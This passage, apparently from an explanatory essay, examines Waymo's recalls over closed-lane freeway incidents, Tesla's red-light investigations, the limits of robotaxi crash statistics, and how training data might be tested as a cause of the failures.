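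NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to the cars putting too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better perception would help a car that doesn't recognise the zone, but a car that recognises it and enters anyway, perhaps to avoid a slow lorry, needs different priorities. Waymo changed both perception and priorities. It also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone and let remote assistants do more to help them there. It began installing the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June.

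The problem recurred in the autumn. Waymo's second recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, noting that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. The DMV cited, for example, a car that tried to pass police vehicles as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too, and on 19 November it filed the second recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles, before it had a final remedy.

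The second recall shows that the June update did not solve the whole problem, and that Waymo's checks before returning to freeways did not reveal this. The update may still have helped. There were 13 incidents in April and May and 11 in the autumn, but these counts are hard to compare because Waymo's fleet was larger by autumn and we don't know how many closed lanes the cars encountered in each period.

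The incidents may have returned for at least three reasons. The June update may have worked for the layouts in which the first cars failed but not for others. A later release may have undone part of it, much as the August 2025 release brought out the school-bus fault. Or a new cause may have produced the same behaviour in the autumn. To distinguish these, engineers would have to replay the autumn scenes with the May, June and October software. If the June version handles them and the October version doesn't, a later change caused the failures. If both fail, the June repair was too narrow.

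The last column gives a plausible explanation in the training data for each of these problems. These explanations are guesses, and no official finding supports any of them.

| Case | What the cars did | Waymo's explanation | Possible cause in the training pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Slowed or stopped, then drove past | A new prediction method made cars think they were blocking the bus | Most stopped buses in the recordings soon pulled away |
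| Flooded road | Slowed and drove into the water | The system may slow without stopping on faster roads | Recorded drivers mostly slowed for shallow puddles and continued |
| Closed lanes, spring 2026 | Passed closure signs or drove between cones | Wrong priorities, failed recognition, or both | Few clips showed closed lanes beside moving traffic |
| Hand signals | Stopped, then moved off | The car lost sight of the officer | Few clips showed an officer disappearing from view |

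All four guesses sound reasonable, but they call for caution because someone who knows how a failure turned out can nearly always think of missing training clips that would explain it.

### Tesla's red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into Tesla cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane while Full Self-Driving was on. The investigation began with 58 incident reports. Several concerned the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there.

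Repeated failures at one junction are unlikely to be chance. The signals there may be unusual, another light may be visible behind the correct one, or the training data may have contained few clips of such a layout. If Tesla corrected the behaviour only at that junction, for instance through map data, cars could still run red lights wherever the same layout occurs. If it retrained the network on clips from Joppa, the fix might also work at similar junctions but could have side effects elsewhere.

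In December 2025, after counting about 80 incidents, NHTSA asked Tesla for complaints, crash reports and the company's assessment of the causes. These incidents are harder to interpret than Waymo's because a supervising driver can intervene. A driver who brakes in time may never report the mistake, and when a car runs a red light, both the system and the driver have failed to stop it.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. Former Tesla labellers described a project on sun glare, so the company was evidently using clips of it. But extra clips can help only if the image still contains some trace of the pedestrian. If glare has completely hidden the pedestrian, the network can at best learn to recognise that the camera is blinded and slow down or alert the driver.

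NHTSA later opened another investigation, into Tesla's Cybercab, one day after the vehicle launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### What the crash record leaves out

Waymo's crash record is much better than this list of incidents might suggest. In December 2025, the company claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. NPR notes that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reportedly found roughly 65% fewer crashes.

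Researchers compare automated and human drivers by their crashes per mile. People often don't report minor collisions, so including them can make human drivers look safer than they are. The miles must also be comparable. A robotaxi that stays off flooded roads avoids some of the most dangerous driving, while a human average includes it, along with drunk drivers and old cars. Crash totals can make robotaxis look worse because they don't account for miles driven. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but the Los Angeles Times found that its crash rate per million miles was falling.

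Even careful crash statistics leave out most of the behaviour in the Waymo recalls. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus incidents covered by its recall or in the autumn's closed-lane incidents, so none of them would raise its crash rate. The behaviour is still dangerous because a car could hit a child crossing in front of a school bus or a worker standing in a closed lane.

A crash can also happen when the system did nothing wrong, so a collision alone doesn't show that the system had learned too little caution. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before the impact. The child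 reported minor injuries. The car may still have been going too fast, since there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. At 10 mph, the same braking would have stopped it in about a third of the distance.

### The missing half of the evidence

None of Waymo's recall reports on school buses, flooding and the first closed-lane incidents names the training pool as a cause. The field headed "Description of the cause" is blank in all three. The school-bus report explains the fault in another field, but traces it no further than the change in the prediction method. The press accounts of the two November recalls do not mention training data either.

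NHTSA's questions mostly concern the incidents. In its letter to Waymo, the agency asks for the software version in each car, video from before and after each violation, the paths the system planned, the movements it predicted for other road users, and any exchange with a remote assistant. Waymo must also explain each decision and list relevant design changes since March 2020. The letter's definition of the system includes "data", so a full answer could cover training data, but none of the 12 requests mentions it explicitly.

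To show that the pool caused the school-bus fault, investigators would need the prediction software and the training data from before and after the August 2025 release, including the data's labels, mixture weights and the source of each clip. Engineers could then train each version of the software on each version of the data, repeat each of the four combinations several times, and test the results on recorded school-bus stops. If cars were wrongly classified as blocking the bus whenever the new data was used, regardless of the software version, the data would be the likely cause. If the error occurred only with the new software, regardless of the data version, the data would not be the cause. If the error required both the new software and the new data, the cause would be their combination.

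Waymo could run this experiment only if it had kept the old pool unchanged, along with the automatic labels from that time, because relabelling the clips with a newer network would change the data under test.
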